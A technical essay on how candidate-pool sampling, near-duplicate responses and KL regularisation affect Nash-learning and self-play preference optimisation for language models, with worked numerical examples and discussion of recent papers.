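A policy that chooses candidates to make response a win should tend to omit c under the original preferences and b under the reversed ones. If the policy just rarely writes c, it should omit c equally often under both. Popularity would not explain a switch from omitting c to omitting b, because b and c have equal average win rates under each set of preferences. With 100 pools per set, if c were omitted from 80% of pools under the original preferences and 60% under the reversed ones, the difference would be about three standard errors.

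A positive result would need repeating with different topics and with b or c as the favoured answer, since a particular phrase in the prompt might cause the switch. A negative result would not rule out structural influence, because if c is missing from 60% of pools under both descriptions, its absence can still decide the outcome.

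## How temperature, best-of-n and self-play fill the pool with near-duplicates

Ordinary sampling repeats common answers and misses rare ones. Suppose the policy in the running example gives answer a 90% of the time, b 8% and c 2%. If we draw five samples, there is a 59% chance that all of them are answer a, and only a 10% chance that any of them is answer c. Temperature, best-of-n selection and self-play each affect how many copies and how many different answers training compares.

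### Temperature

At temperature T, a model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If temperature acted on whole answers, it would have these effects on five samples:

| Temperature | Shares of a, b, c | All five give a | At least one gives c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2%, 0.8%, 0.05% | 96% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 90%, 8%, 2% | 59% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 78%, 16%, 6% | 29% | 27% |

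Even at a temperature of 1.5, only about 14% of pools contain all three answers. In every other pool, the equilibrium puts all the probability on one answer.

Language models apply temperature to one token at a time, though, and an answer may depend on several tokens. Suppose the model reaches c only by choosing the less likely of two options three times in a row, with a 27% chance each time. The overall chance is still 2%. A temperature of 1.5 raises each chance to 34% but the overall chance only to 4%, so five samples include c 18% of the time, instead of the 27% when temperature applies to the whole answer.

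Temperature also affects tokens that change only the wording. Suppose an answer has twenty places where the model chooses between two synonyms, and at temperature 1 it picks the likelier one 90% of the time. Two samples then match word for word 2% of the time, compared with 61% at temperature 0.5 and almost never at 1.5. Much of the extra variety at higher temperatures therefore comes from turning exact copies into rewordings. Exact copies cannot shift the maximal lottery, but rewordings with slightly different margins can, so a higher temperature is not always safer.

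Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If a single token decided between the three answers, only a would be kept at temperature 1. At 1.5, a and b together have 94% of the probability, so c would still never appear.

*p-less Sampling* (2025) reports how diversity changes with temperature on QASC, a set of science questions. With two common sampling methods, the diversity score stayed at about 0.63 from temperature 0.5 to 1. It rose to between 0.75 and 0.79 at 1.5 and to about 1 at 2, but answers were less accurate at high temperatures.

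### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so it cannot keep an answer that is not in the sample. If c has a probability of 2%, sixteen samples include it 28% of the time, and it takes 149 samples to reach 95%.

When a fixed reward model scores each response separately, duplicates only take up places that other answers could have had. But if a response's score is its win rate within the sample, the selected response is the sample's Borda winner, and duplicates can change which response wins. The table shows three pools of five responses, counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win.

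| Copies of a, b, c | Win rate of a | Win rate of b | Win rate of c | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.64 | c | a |
| 1, 3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.44 | b | c |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.52 | b | a |

Answer c is the best response when the pool repeats a and the worst when it repeats b.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), a method for approximating the Nash equilibrium, uses this kind of selection. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, ran it in rounds:

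1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt at temperature 1.0, with no top-p cut.
2. PairRM, a small preference model, compares every pair.
3. The algorithm estimates each response's win rate against the policy by averaging over the five samples.
4. It keeps the best and worst responses as a pair and discards the other three.
5. Training pushes the logarithm of each kept response's new probability divided by its old one toward η(win rate − 1/2).

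The next round starts from the updated policy with new prompts. SPPO chooses the pair by averaging PairRM's raw scores, which are log-odds, rather than win rates. In the running example, the two methods agree on the best and worst answers in every pool of five that contains all three.

Wu and colleagues also tried estimating the win rates from the selected pair alone. After three rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.3%, compared with 28.5% when they used all five responses. They conclude that SPPO tolerates noisy win rates. But both versions chose the pair from five responses, so the comparison does not test how duplicates affect that choice.

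Researchers have tried other ways of choosing pairs, mostly for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred response matters most, and cites similar results whether the rejected response is the worst in the sample or a random one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) drew 200 samples per prompt, enough to include an answer like c 98% of the time. For one model, pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean reward with one two standard deviations below it beat the best-and-worst rule by about three percentage points. But *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found no gain from choosing the preferred response to difficult prompts out of 20 samples instead of five.

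These results measure the quality of the trained model, and a higher win rate does not show that the pools contained more answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) keeps the generation procedure fixed and varies only the judge and the pair-selection method, so the current policy still supplies every candidate.

### Training on two versions of the same answer

When all five samples give a, the best and worst responses are two wordings of a. With the starting shares above, this happens for 59% of pools. In these pools, the update trains the policy on wording and provides no direct evidence about b or c. The best-of-16 procedure in *BEACON* (2025) drops a prompt if all its responses receive identical rewards, but rewordings will often receive slightly different rewards.

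Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM often assigns a large margin between two responses that mean almost the same thing. SPPO treats these margins as precise targets. With its η of 1,000, a win rate of 0.51 sets a target of multiplying the response's probability by e^10, or about 22,000. Training presumably stops far short of this, but the target shows how strongly a small error can affect the policy.

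Their method, S-SPPO, makes two changes. It measures the similarity S between the two responses with an embedding model and moves the target win rate toward one half:

adjusted win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S)(win rate − 1/2).

With a similarity of 0.9, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.54. S-SPPO also adds a penalty that pushes the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart so that they don't collapse together.

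After three rounds of training from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, S-SPPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 44.8% for SPPO. Using only S-SPPO's adjusted win rates gave 46.2%, and using only its penalty gave 45.2%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended prompts, SPPO's score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 between the first and third rounds, while S-SPPO's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. The gains suggest that spurious preferences between near-duplicates were hurting training, but they do not show that the policy kept more distinct answers.

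The adjustment can also change the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that the game remains constant-sum, so self-play can still converge, but to the equilibrium of the game with the adjusted margins. Suppose an embedding gives a and c a similarity of 0.9, perhaps because they differ only by the word "not", and gives the other pairs a similarity of zero. Then c's margin over a shrinks from 0.6 to 0.06, and the lottery becomes 61% a, 9% b and 30% c. Chen and colleagues point out that such a mistake only weakens the update from a comparison and never reverses it. No majority changes sides here, but b's share still falls from 50% to 9%.

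### How self-play treats copies

SPPO, like the algorithm by Munos and colleagues without its KL penalty, approximates an update that multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηw), where w is the response's win rate against the current policy, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Copies of an answer that tie with each other have the same w, so the update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and their total probability changes exactly as if they were one response.

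If some exact clones beat others, the winning wordings become more probable relative to the losing ones. The group's total probability grows slightly faster than a single response's would, but the difference per step is proportional to η² when η is small, so it disappears as the steps shrink.

A response with zero probability stays at zero, because multiplication cannot revive it.

If the policy overuses an answer, the answer that beats it gains probability. Self-play approaches the equilibrium this way, but it can take a long time. The table shows the results of applying the update exactly, starting from the policy above, with η = 4 and every response compared in every round.

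| Round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 63% | 3% | 34% |
| 5 | 16% | 3% | 81% |
| 7 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Equilibrium | 33% | 50% | 17% |

Answer b should end up with half the probability, but its share falls for the first four rounds. This happens because b loses to a, and c is still too rare for b to benefit from beating it. By round 7, c has far more than its equilibrium share, so stopping early can leave the policy far from equilibrium.

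Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches equilibrium, at a distance that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The proof requires η to shrink at the same rate and assumes that the policy can fit each update. They ran their experiments for only three rounds, with η = 1,000, and evaluated the policy from each round rather than the average, so we can infer little from the guarantee about the policies they tested.

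Small pools also cause errors. When a pool of five lacks c, the estimated win rates leave out the response that most clearly shows a is overused. Win rates also go out of date, because SPPO generates responses at the start of each round and then trains on them repeatedly. Against the starting policy, c has a win rate of 0.75 and b has 0.41. If the policy moves mostly to c during the round, b becomes the better response, but training still uses the old win rates and keeps favouring c. *RSPO* (2025) adds that several rounds of SPPO can take the policy far from the reference policy, where the preference model may be less accurate.

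### When one answer beats all the others

If there is a Condorcet winner, self-play gradually fills the pool with copies of it, as it should.

The same thing happens when an answer wins only because the pool is incomplete. At temperature 0.5, c would appear in about one pool in 400, and a beats b. Training would then increase a's share, making c even rarer in later pools.

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) object to the collapse even when the Condorcet winner is genuine. They consider a system that generates k responses and lets the user choose one. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, Nash learning always gives the majority's answer, so if the system generates ten responses, all ten are copies of that answer and 40% of people still don't get the one they prefer.

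Their alternative is a game with k + 1 players, in which each player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its response to all the others. They prove that this game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy. If that policy generates k responses, a random person will find at least one of them as good as any given alternative with probability at least k/(k + 1). No method can guarantee a higher probability in general.

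With the 60–40 split and two responses per user, the equilibrium policy gives the majority's answer 55% of the time and the minority's 45%. Compared with always giving either one of these answers, at least one of the two responses is as good or better for 88% of people. With only one response per user, this policy would lose to one that always gives the majority's answer. Whether the collapse is a fault therefore depends partly on how many responses people see. In either case, a pool of copies no longer supplies comparisons that could reveal a mistake about which answer wins.

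### How much variety models produce

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer 100 open-ended queries 50 times each, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. They measured similarity with text embeddings, which give responses to unrelated prompts a score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8.

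With min-p sampling, which adapts its cut-off to the model's confidence, 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8 at temperature 2.0. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two models once wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Adding responses from other models to the pool may therefore bring in fewer new answers than the number of models suggests.

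Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that responses to unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison. They compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but a high score does not establish that two responses give the same answer.

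Schaeffer and colleagues sorted responses by content, using a language model to label what each metaphor compared time to. Among 2,150 responses from 43 of the models in the original study, 90.2% used a river and 4.5% used a thief, the next most common comparison. These shares can overlap because some responses contained several metaphors. Still, the pattern is close to the 90%, 8% and 2% in the example, with one dominant answer and several rare ones.

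Responses about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so other prompts may produce more balanced pools. They also note that neither study has a human comparison group. People might choose a river nearly as often as models do, in which case the models wouldn't be unusually repetitive, but a pool with few alternatives would still limit training.

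In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked how the variety of responses changes during training. They drew 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6 from 13 versions of the open language model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The average semantic distance between responses fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final reasoning model and 0.11 in the final instruction-following model. The effective number of distinct responses fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

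Variety in wording stayed level or increased. In story writing, the reasoning model's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so samples like these are rewordings rather than exact copies.

Much of the loss came before preference training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, removed 62% of the base model's semantic variety in the reasoning line and 38% in the instruction-following line. DPO then removed another 4% and 23% of the original variety, respectively. SPPO's experiments also began with instruction-tuned models, so their pools may have lacked variety from the first round.

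Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 38% of the decline remained on a programming benchmark and 83% on a test of following instructions. Embeddings can also miss disagreement. The reasoning model's responses to contested questions had become similar in embedding space, but according to a separate classifier, they still often contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or inconsistency.

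*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) found a similar narrowing in board games, where the correct moves are known. It tested versions of Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants, sampling eight moves in each of 200 positions per game. Reasoning before moving reduced variety in 21 of 24 comparisons, often without improving accuracy. Fine-tuning on one optimal move per position made the model almost deterministic when it reasoned first. Training on all the optimal moves preserved more variety at similar accuracy on positions from the training set. Keeping only the best response in a preference pool might similarly reduce variety, but open-ended prompts have no list of optimal answers.

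### Sampling different answers on purpose

Developers can change the prompt instead of the temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of unclassifiable responses roughly doubled. Rewording therefore seems better at making the dominant answer less common than at producing new answers. That could still bring rare answers into a small pool more often.

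A more direct method is to have the model choose an approach before it writes a response. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, compared two ways of doing this:

- **Verbalized Sampling** asks the model to list several approaches with estimated probabilities.
- **GROOT** asks it to draw up a tree of decisions and follow different branches.

In both cases, the model then writes a separate response for each approach. Gurung and colleagues trained a small model on the results and tested it on programming problems that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The table gives the average share of problems that each version solved at least once in eight attempts on two held-out benchmarks.

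| Source of training responses | Samples per problem | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 0.9% |
| Ordinary sampling | 4 | 1.1% |
| Ordinary sampling at temperature 1.5 | 4 | 2.1% |
| Ordinary sampling | 64 | 1.8% |
| GROOT | 4 | 6.7% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4 | 7.6% |

Four deliberately different attempts were more useful for training than 64 ordinary ones. Temperature did better in a story-planning task, where the model wrote 16 plans for each of 6,295 passages. A plan met the lowest threshold if it made the actual next passage at least 5% more predictable to a language model. With ordinary sampling, 1,921 passages had at least one such plan. Verbalized Sampling raised this number to 2,835, GROOT to 2,775, and a temperature of 1.5 to 5,326. Both tasks reward success at a defined goal, so neither directly shows how many of the answers people disagree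 about would enter a preference pool.

Listing approaches suits Nash learning because the equilibrium needs each answer in the pool only once. But a deliberately varied pool no longer represents the current policy, and SPPO's win rates are meant to measure performance against that policy. Answer c has a win rate of 0.53 in a pool with one copy of each answer, but 0.75 against the policy that gives answer a 90% of the time. Developers would need to weight the responses by the policy's own probabilities or solve the game over the pool directly, as Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang do. The policy would also still write the list of approaches, so if it never lists answer c, that answer has to come from a person or another model.

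## Whether protection against clones survives the pull toward the reference model

The proof that exact clones cannot affect other answers does not cover the KL penalty that developers usually add to Nash learning. With the penalty, an answer's share depends partly on how often the reference policy gives it, so extra wordings can raise the share if they increase the answer's total probability under the reference policy.

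The penalty keeps the policy near responses that the preference model judges more accurately, and Munos and colleagues point out that it can also keep the policy close to one that developers know to be safe. Nayak, Yang and colleagues add in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* that the reference policy can represent prior knowledge about which actions are good. Tang, Yoon and colleagues write in *Game-Theoretic Regularized Self-Play Alignment of Large Language Models* that the penalty is crucial for limiting over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in its training signal, but that self-play researchers have given it too little attention.

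### The condition for equilibrium

Write μ(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives response y. In the penalised game, a player who uses policy π against π′ receives

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ),

where KL(π, μ) is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses drawn from π. Each player pays for its own distance from the reference policy, and τ sets the price. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium, π*.

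Let w(y) be the win rate of response y against π*. If a player moves a little probability from y to z, its win rate changes in proportion to w(z) − w(y), and its penalty changes in proportion to

τ log(π*(z)/μ(z)) − τ log(π*(y)/μ(y)).

At equilibrium no such move helps, so w(y) − τ log(π*(y)/μ(y)) must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) e^(w(y)/τ).

A response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its win rate divided by τ. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept from McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) in which players choose better options more often, but not always. Halpern and colleagues show that the optimal policy in standard RLHF has the same form, with a fixed reward in place of the win rate. The win rate in Nash learning is not fixed,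 because it depends on the policy.

### When the reference policy outweighs a majority

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and 60% of people prefer B to A. Whatever mixture the opponent plays, B's win rate is 0.1 higher than A's. The odds of A to B are therefore

9 × e^(−0.1/τ).

| τ | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
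| 0.05 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 94% |
| No penalty | 0% | 100% |

A remains more common than B, even though most people prefer B, unless τ falls below 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046. If everyone preferred B, A would still make up about 6% of responses at a τ of 0.1.

The penalty has a similar effect in the three-answer example. The reference here is the policy that gives a 90% of the time, b 8% and c 2%.

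| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 44% | 21% |
| No penalty | 33% | 50% | 17% |

When τ is 0.1, c still wins 70% of comparisons against the trained policy. More training would not correct this, because the policy is already at the equilibrium of the penalised game.

### Adding up an answer's wordings

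Let C be an answer cluster whose wordings have equal margins against everything outside the cluster and tie with each other. All of them have the same win rate, w(C), so adding up their probabilities gives

π*(C) ∝ μ(C) e^(w(C)/τ).

Only the total reference probability of the wordings, μ(C), matters, not their number. If B's 10% is spread over eight tied wordings instead of one, B's share at a τ of 0.1 is still 23%. Within the cluster, the wordings keep the proportions they had under the reference policy. A maximal lottery would allow any split among tied wordings, but Brandl and Brandt point out that neither cloning consistency nor composition consistency requires a rule to choose every possible split, so choosing only one violates neither.

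The result changes if new wordings of a response add to its total probability under the reference policy. Suppose developers fine-tune the reference policy on more examples of B in new phrasings, so that it gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. At a τ of 0.1, B's share rises from 23% to 54%, although nobody's preferences have changed.

The same thing can happen with a fixed reference policy when the game covers only a candidate pool. The equilibrium over a pool depends on the relative reference probabilities of its responses. Suppose the pool has one wording of A and one of B, and the reference policy is equally likely to write either. At a τ of 0.1, A gets 27%. If the pool gains eight more wordings of A, each as probable as the first, A's total share rises to 77%. The unpenalised lottery gives B 100% in both pools.

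This violates cloning consistency. The property holds if tied clones divide the reference probability of the response they copy. A developer who solves the game over a pool could estimate how often the reference policy gives each answer, then divide that probability among the answer's wordings. Sampling the same text twice does no harm as long as the solver counts it as one response. If the solver instead gives every sample equal weight, repeated responses get more total weight.

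Fixing the total reference probability of exact clones does not fully protect the result when the clones do not tie with each other. Suppose B's 10% is split equally between two wordings and everyone prefers the first. At τ = 0.1, B's total share falls from 23% to 21%, because favouring the better wording incurs a penalty that makes B less competitive against A. B's weight is multiplied by e^(−k), where k is the KL divergence between the proportions of the wordings at equilibrium and under the reference policy.

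Composition consistency also fails. If 51% of people prefer the first of two equally probable wordings, a maximal lottery gives that wording the cluster's whole share. With a penalty of τ = 0.1, the first wording gets 52.5% of the cluster's share when the cluster is the entire pool, but only 51.2% when the cluster has half the total probability. Composition consistency requires the two percentages to be equal. However, the penalised split is much less sensitive to small errors in the data, because a change from 51% to 49% no longer replaces one wording with the other.

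### Choosing among tied equilibria

If people are evenly split between A and B, the two have equal win rates and the exponentials cancel. The equilibrium is then the reference distribution, 90% A and 10% B, at every τ. Without a penalty, every mixture of A and B would be a maximal lottery, so even a tiny penalty determines which mixture is the equilibrium.

This holds for ties in general. Let π* be the equilibrium of the penalised game and p any maximal lottery. A player cannot gain by switching from π* to p, and p does not lose to π* on average, so p must incur at least as large a penalty as π*. Therefore π* is at least as close to the reference policy, in KL divergence, as every maximal lottery. As τ approaches zero, π* approaches the maximal lottery closest to the reference policy.

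With a uniform reference policy, this is the maximal lottery with the highest *Shannon entropy*, the standard measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Maximising entropy is not a neutral way to break ties between answers, because it treats each wording as a separate string. If A has one wording, B has eight, and all nine strings tie, each string gets 1/9, so B gets 8/9 in total.

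Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when using game equilibria to rank AI models. Their games have many equilibria, and a common way to select one is to start from the uniform distribution with a high τ and gradually lower τ. Copies of an option shift the starting point and can change which equilibrium the procedure reaches.

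The problem can also affect ratings. Marris and colleagues list Nash averaging, which rates each option by its expected payoff against the maximum-entropy equilibrium, as clone invariant for two-player zero-sum games. The invariance can fail when distinct options tie. Suppose A and B tie, and a third response, z, loses to A by a margin of 0.5 and to B by 0.1. With one copy of each, the maximum-entropy equilibrium is half A and half B, and z's rating is −0.3. With eight copies of B, z's rating rises to −0.14.

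Marris and colleagues' method avoids the selection problem by computing ratings that are unique even when many equilibria produce them. A language model, though, must give each response a particular probability, so it can represent only one of those equilibria.

### Affinity entropy

Liu and colleagues' solution, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, is *affinity entropy*. It requires a table K that gives the similarity of every pair of options, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that they are clones. In the version they use to select equilibria, the affinity entropy of a distribution x is

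H(x) = 1 − Σᵢ ((Ux)ᵢ)²,

where U is K with each column divided by the square root of its sum of squares.

In the example with nine strings, suppose K gives the eight wordings of B a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to A. Each column for B contains eight ones, so U divides them by √8. The eight terms for B then add up to the square of B's total probability, and

H(x) = 1 − x(A)² − x(B)².

Affinity entropy is highest when A and B each get half the probability, however many wordings B has. The method replaces the uniform distribution with the distribution that maximises affinity entropy as the target of the KL penalty. This changes μ in the equilibrium condition, which makes the equilibrium resistant to clones.

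If the wordings of B are only partly similar to each other, the correction is partial.

| Similarity between wordings of B | B's share at maximum affinity entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 75% |
| 0 | 89% |

The repair therefore depends on a good measure of similarity. Liu and colleagues treat two options as similar if they earn about the same payoff against every combination of the other players' choices. They set the similarity to e^(−D/(2σ)²), where D is the average squared difference in payoff when the other players choose uniformly at random, and σ is a width parameter.

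The nine strings all tie, so every string has the same payoff against every other, and this measure treats A as another clone of B. The affinity entropy is then zero for every distribution over the strings and cannot be used to choose among them. To separate A from B, the measure would have to use their meaning, or the pool would need a response, such as z, against which they perform differently.

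Even then, the result depends on σ. With a σ of 0.1 and one copy each of A, B and z, the similarity between A and B is 0.26. With eight copies of B it rises to 0.67, because D averages over the pool and A and B now do equally well against most of it. With a σ of 0.01, A and B count as distinct in both pools. But if σ is too small, wordings with slightly different margins no longer count as similar, and each gets separate weight again.

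Liu and colleagues tested their method on a leaderboard of 17 language models, using 500 prompts and treating the choice of prompt as a third player's move. They then added copies of prompts on which the model Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Under Elo, a chess rating system that many leaderboards use, Gemini's rank had fallen significantly by 250 copies. Under their equilibrium ratings, it stayed first with up to 500. When they selected equilibria with Shannon entropy instead, the rankings were no longer immune to the copies. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover near-duplicates, although the rankings degraded gradually.

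Applying the idea to Nash learning would require changing the reference distribution for every prompt and recognising which texts give the same answer. Another approach is to change how the penalty measures distance. Na et al. (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, replace KL divergence with a distance that accounts for meaning, and report better results than with KL. Such a distance can make the penalty small for moving probability between wordings of one answer. Moving it from answer A to answer B would still incur a large penalty, so the reference policy would keep its influence over which answer people receive.

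### What the penalty protects

The penalty makes the equilibrium less sensitive to small differences in margins. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) use penalised preference games to rank AI systems, and adapt a result that limits how far the equilibrium can move when the payoffs change. For the KL penalty, a similar argument shows that if no win rate changes by more than ε, at most ε/(2τ) of the probability moves. Errors of one percentage point in the win rates can therefore move at most five percentage points of probability when τ is 0.1, and at most 50 when τ is 0.01.

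This provides a guarantee about near-duplicates that maximal lotteries lack. If a near-clone splits the reference probability with the response it copies, and its win rates are within ε of those of an exact, tied clone, the other responses' shares change by at most ε/(2τ) in any pool. In Delemazure's profile with 1,001 voters, a single voter's ranking allowed a near-clone to take all the probability under maximal lotteries. Every win rate in that profile is within 0.05 percentage points of one half, so at a τ of 0.1 the equilibrium stays within 0.25 percentage points of the reference distribution. The drawback is that when votes are close, the equilibrium depends almost entirely on the reference policy.

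A penalty also makes training easier to analyse. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy in their main algorithm, not just the average of past policies, approaches the penalised equilibrium. After T steps, its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), so halving τ quadruples the number of steps needed for the same guarantee.

The penalty protects against unreliable responses when the reference policy gives them low probability. Suppose the preference model wrongly predicts that 95% of people would prefer a nonsensical text to any sensible answer, and the reference policy writes that text once in a billion attempts. The nonsense would get all the probability without a penalty, but with one it reaches 50% only if τ is below about 0.022. In the example with A and B, any τ between 0.022 and 0.046 would let B overtake A while keeping the nonsense below 50%.

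But the penalty suppresses a good answer as much as an equally rare mistake. If 80% of people really prefer an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times, that answer also reaches 50% only when τ is below 0.022. Misjudged texts can also add up. A thousand tied texts like the nonsensical one would together reach 50% at a τ of about 0.033.

### Korkmaz's axiomatic results

Some research in social choice theory also supports the penalty. Ma and colleagues cite Ezgi Korkmaz's *The Axiomatic Value of Regularization in AI Alignment from Human Preferences*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, which appears to describe the same work, proves that regularisation improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, another name for the maximal lottery. Borda's rule still fails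 key axioms when regularised. The paper concludes that developers have a principled reason to prefer methods based on the von Neumann winner to standard RLHF.

The improvement cannot extend to every axiom in its usual form. Maximal lotteries always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists, but in the example with A and B, the penalised equilibrium can give the Condorcet winner a probability of only 23%.

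Ma and colleagues list the axioms that the KL-penalised equilibrium satisfies, which need not hold under other penalties. The list does not include independence of clones. A version of that axiom would have to specify how cloning a response changes the reference probabilities. The equilibrium satisfies the axiom if tied clones divide the original's reference probability, but not if each clone adds reference probability of its own.
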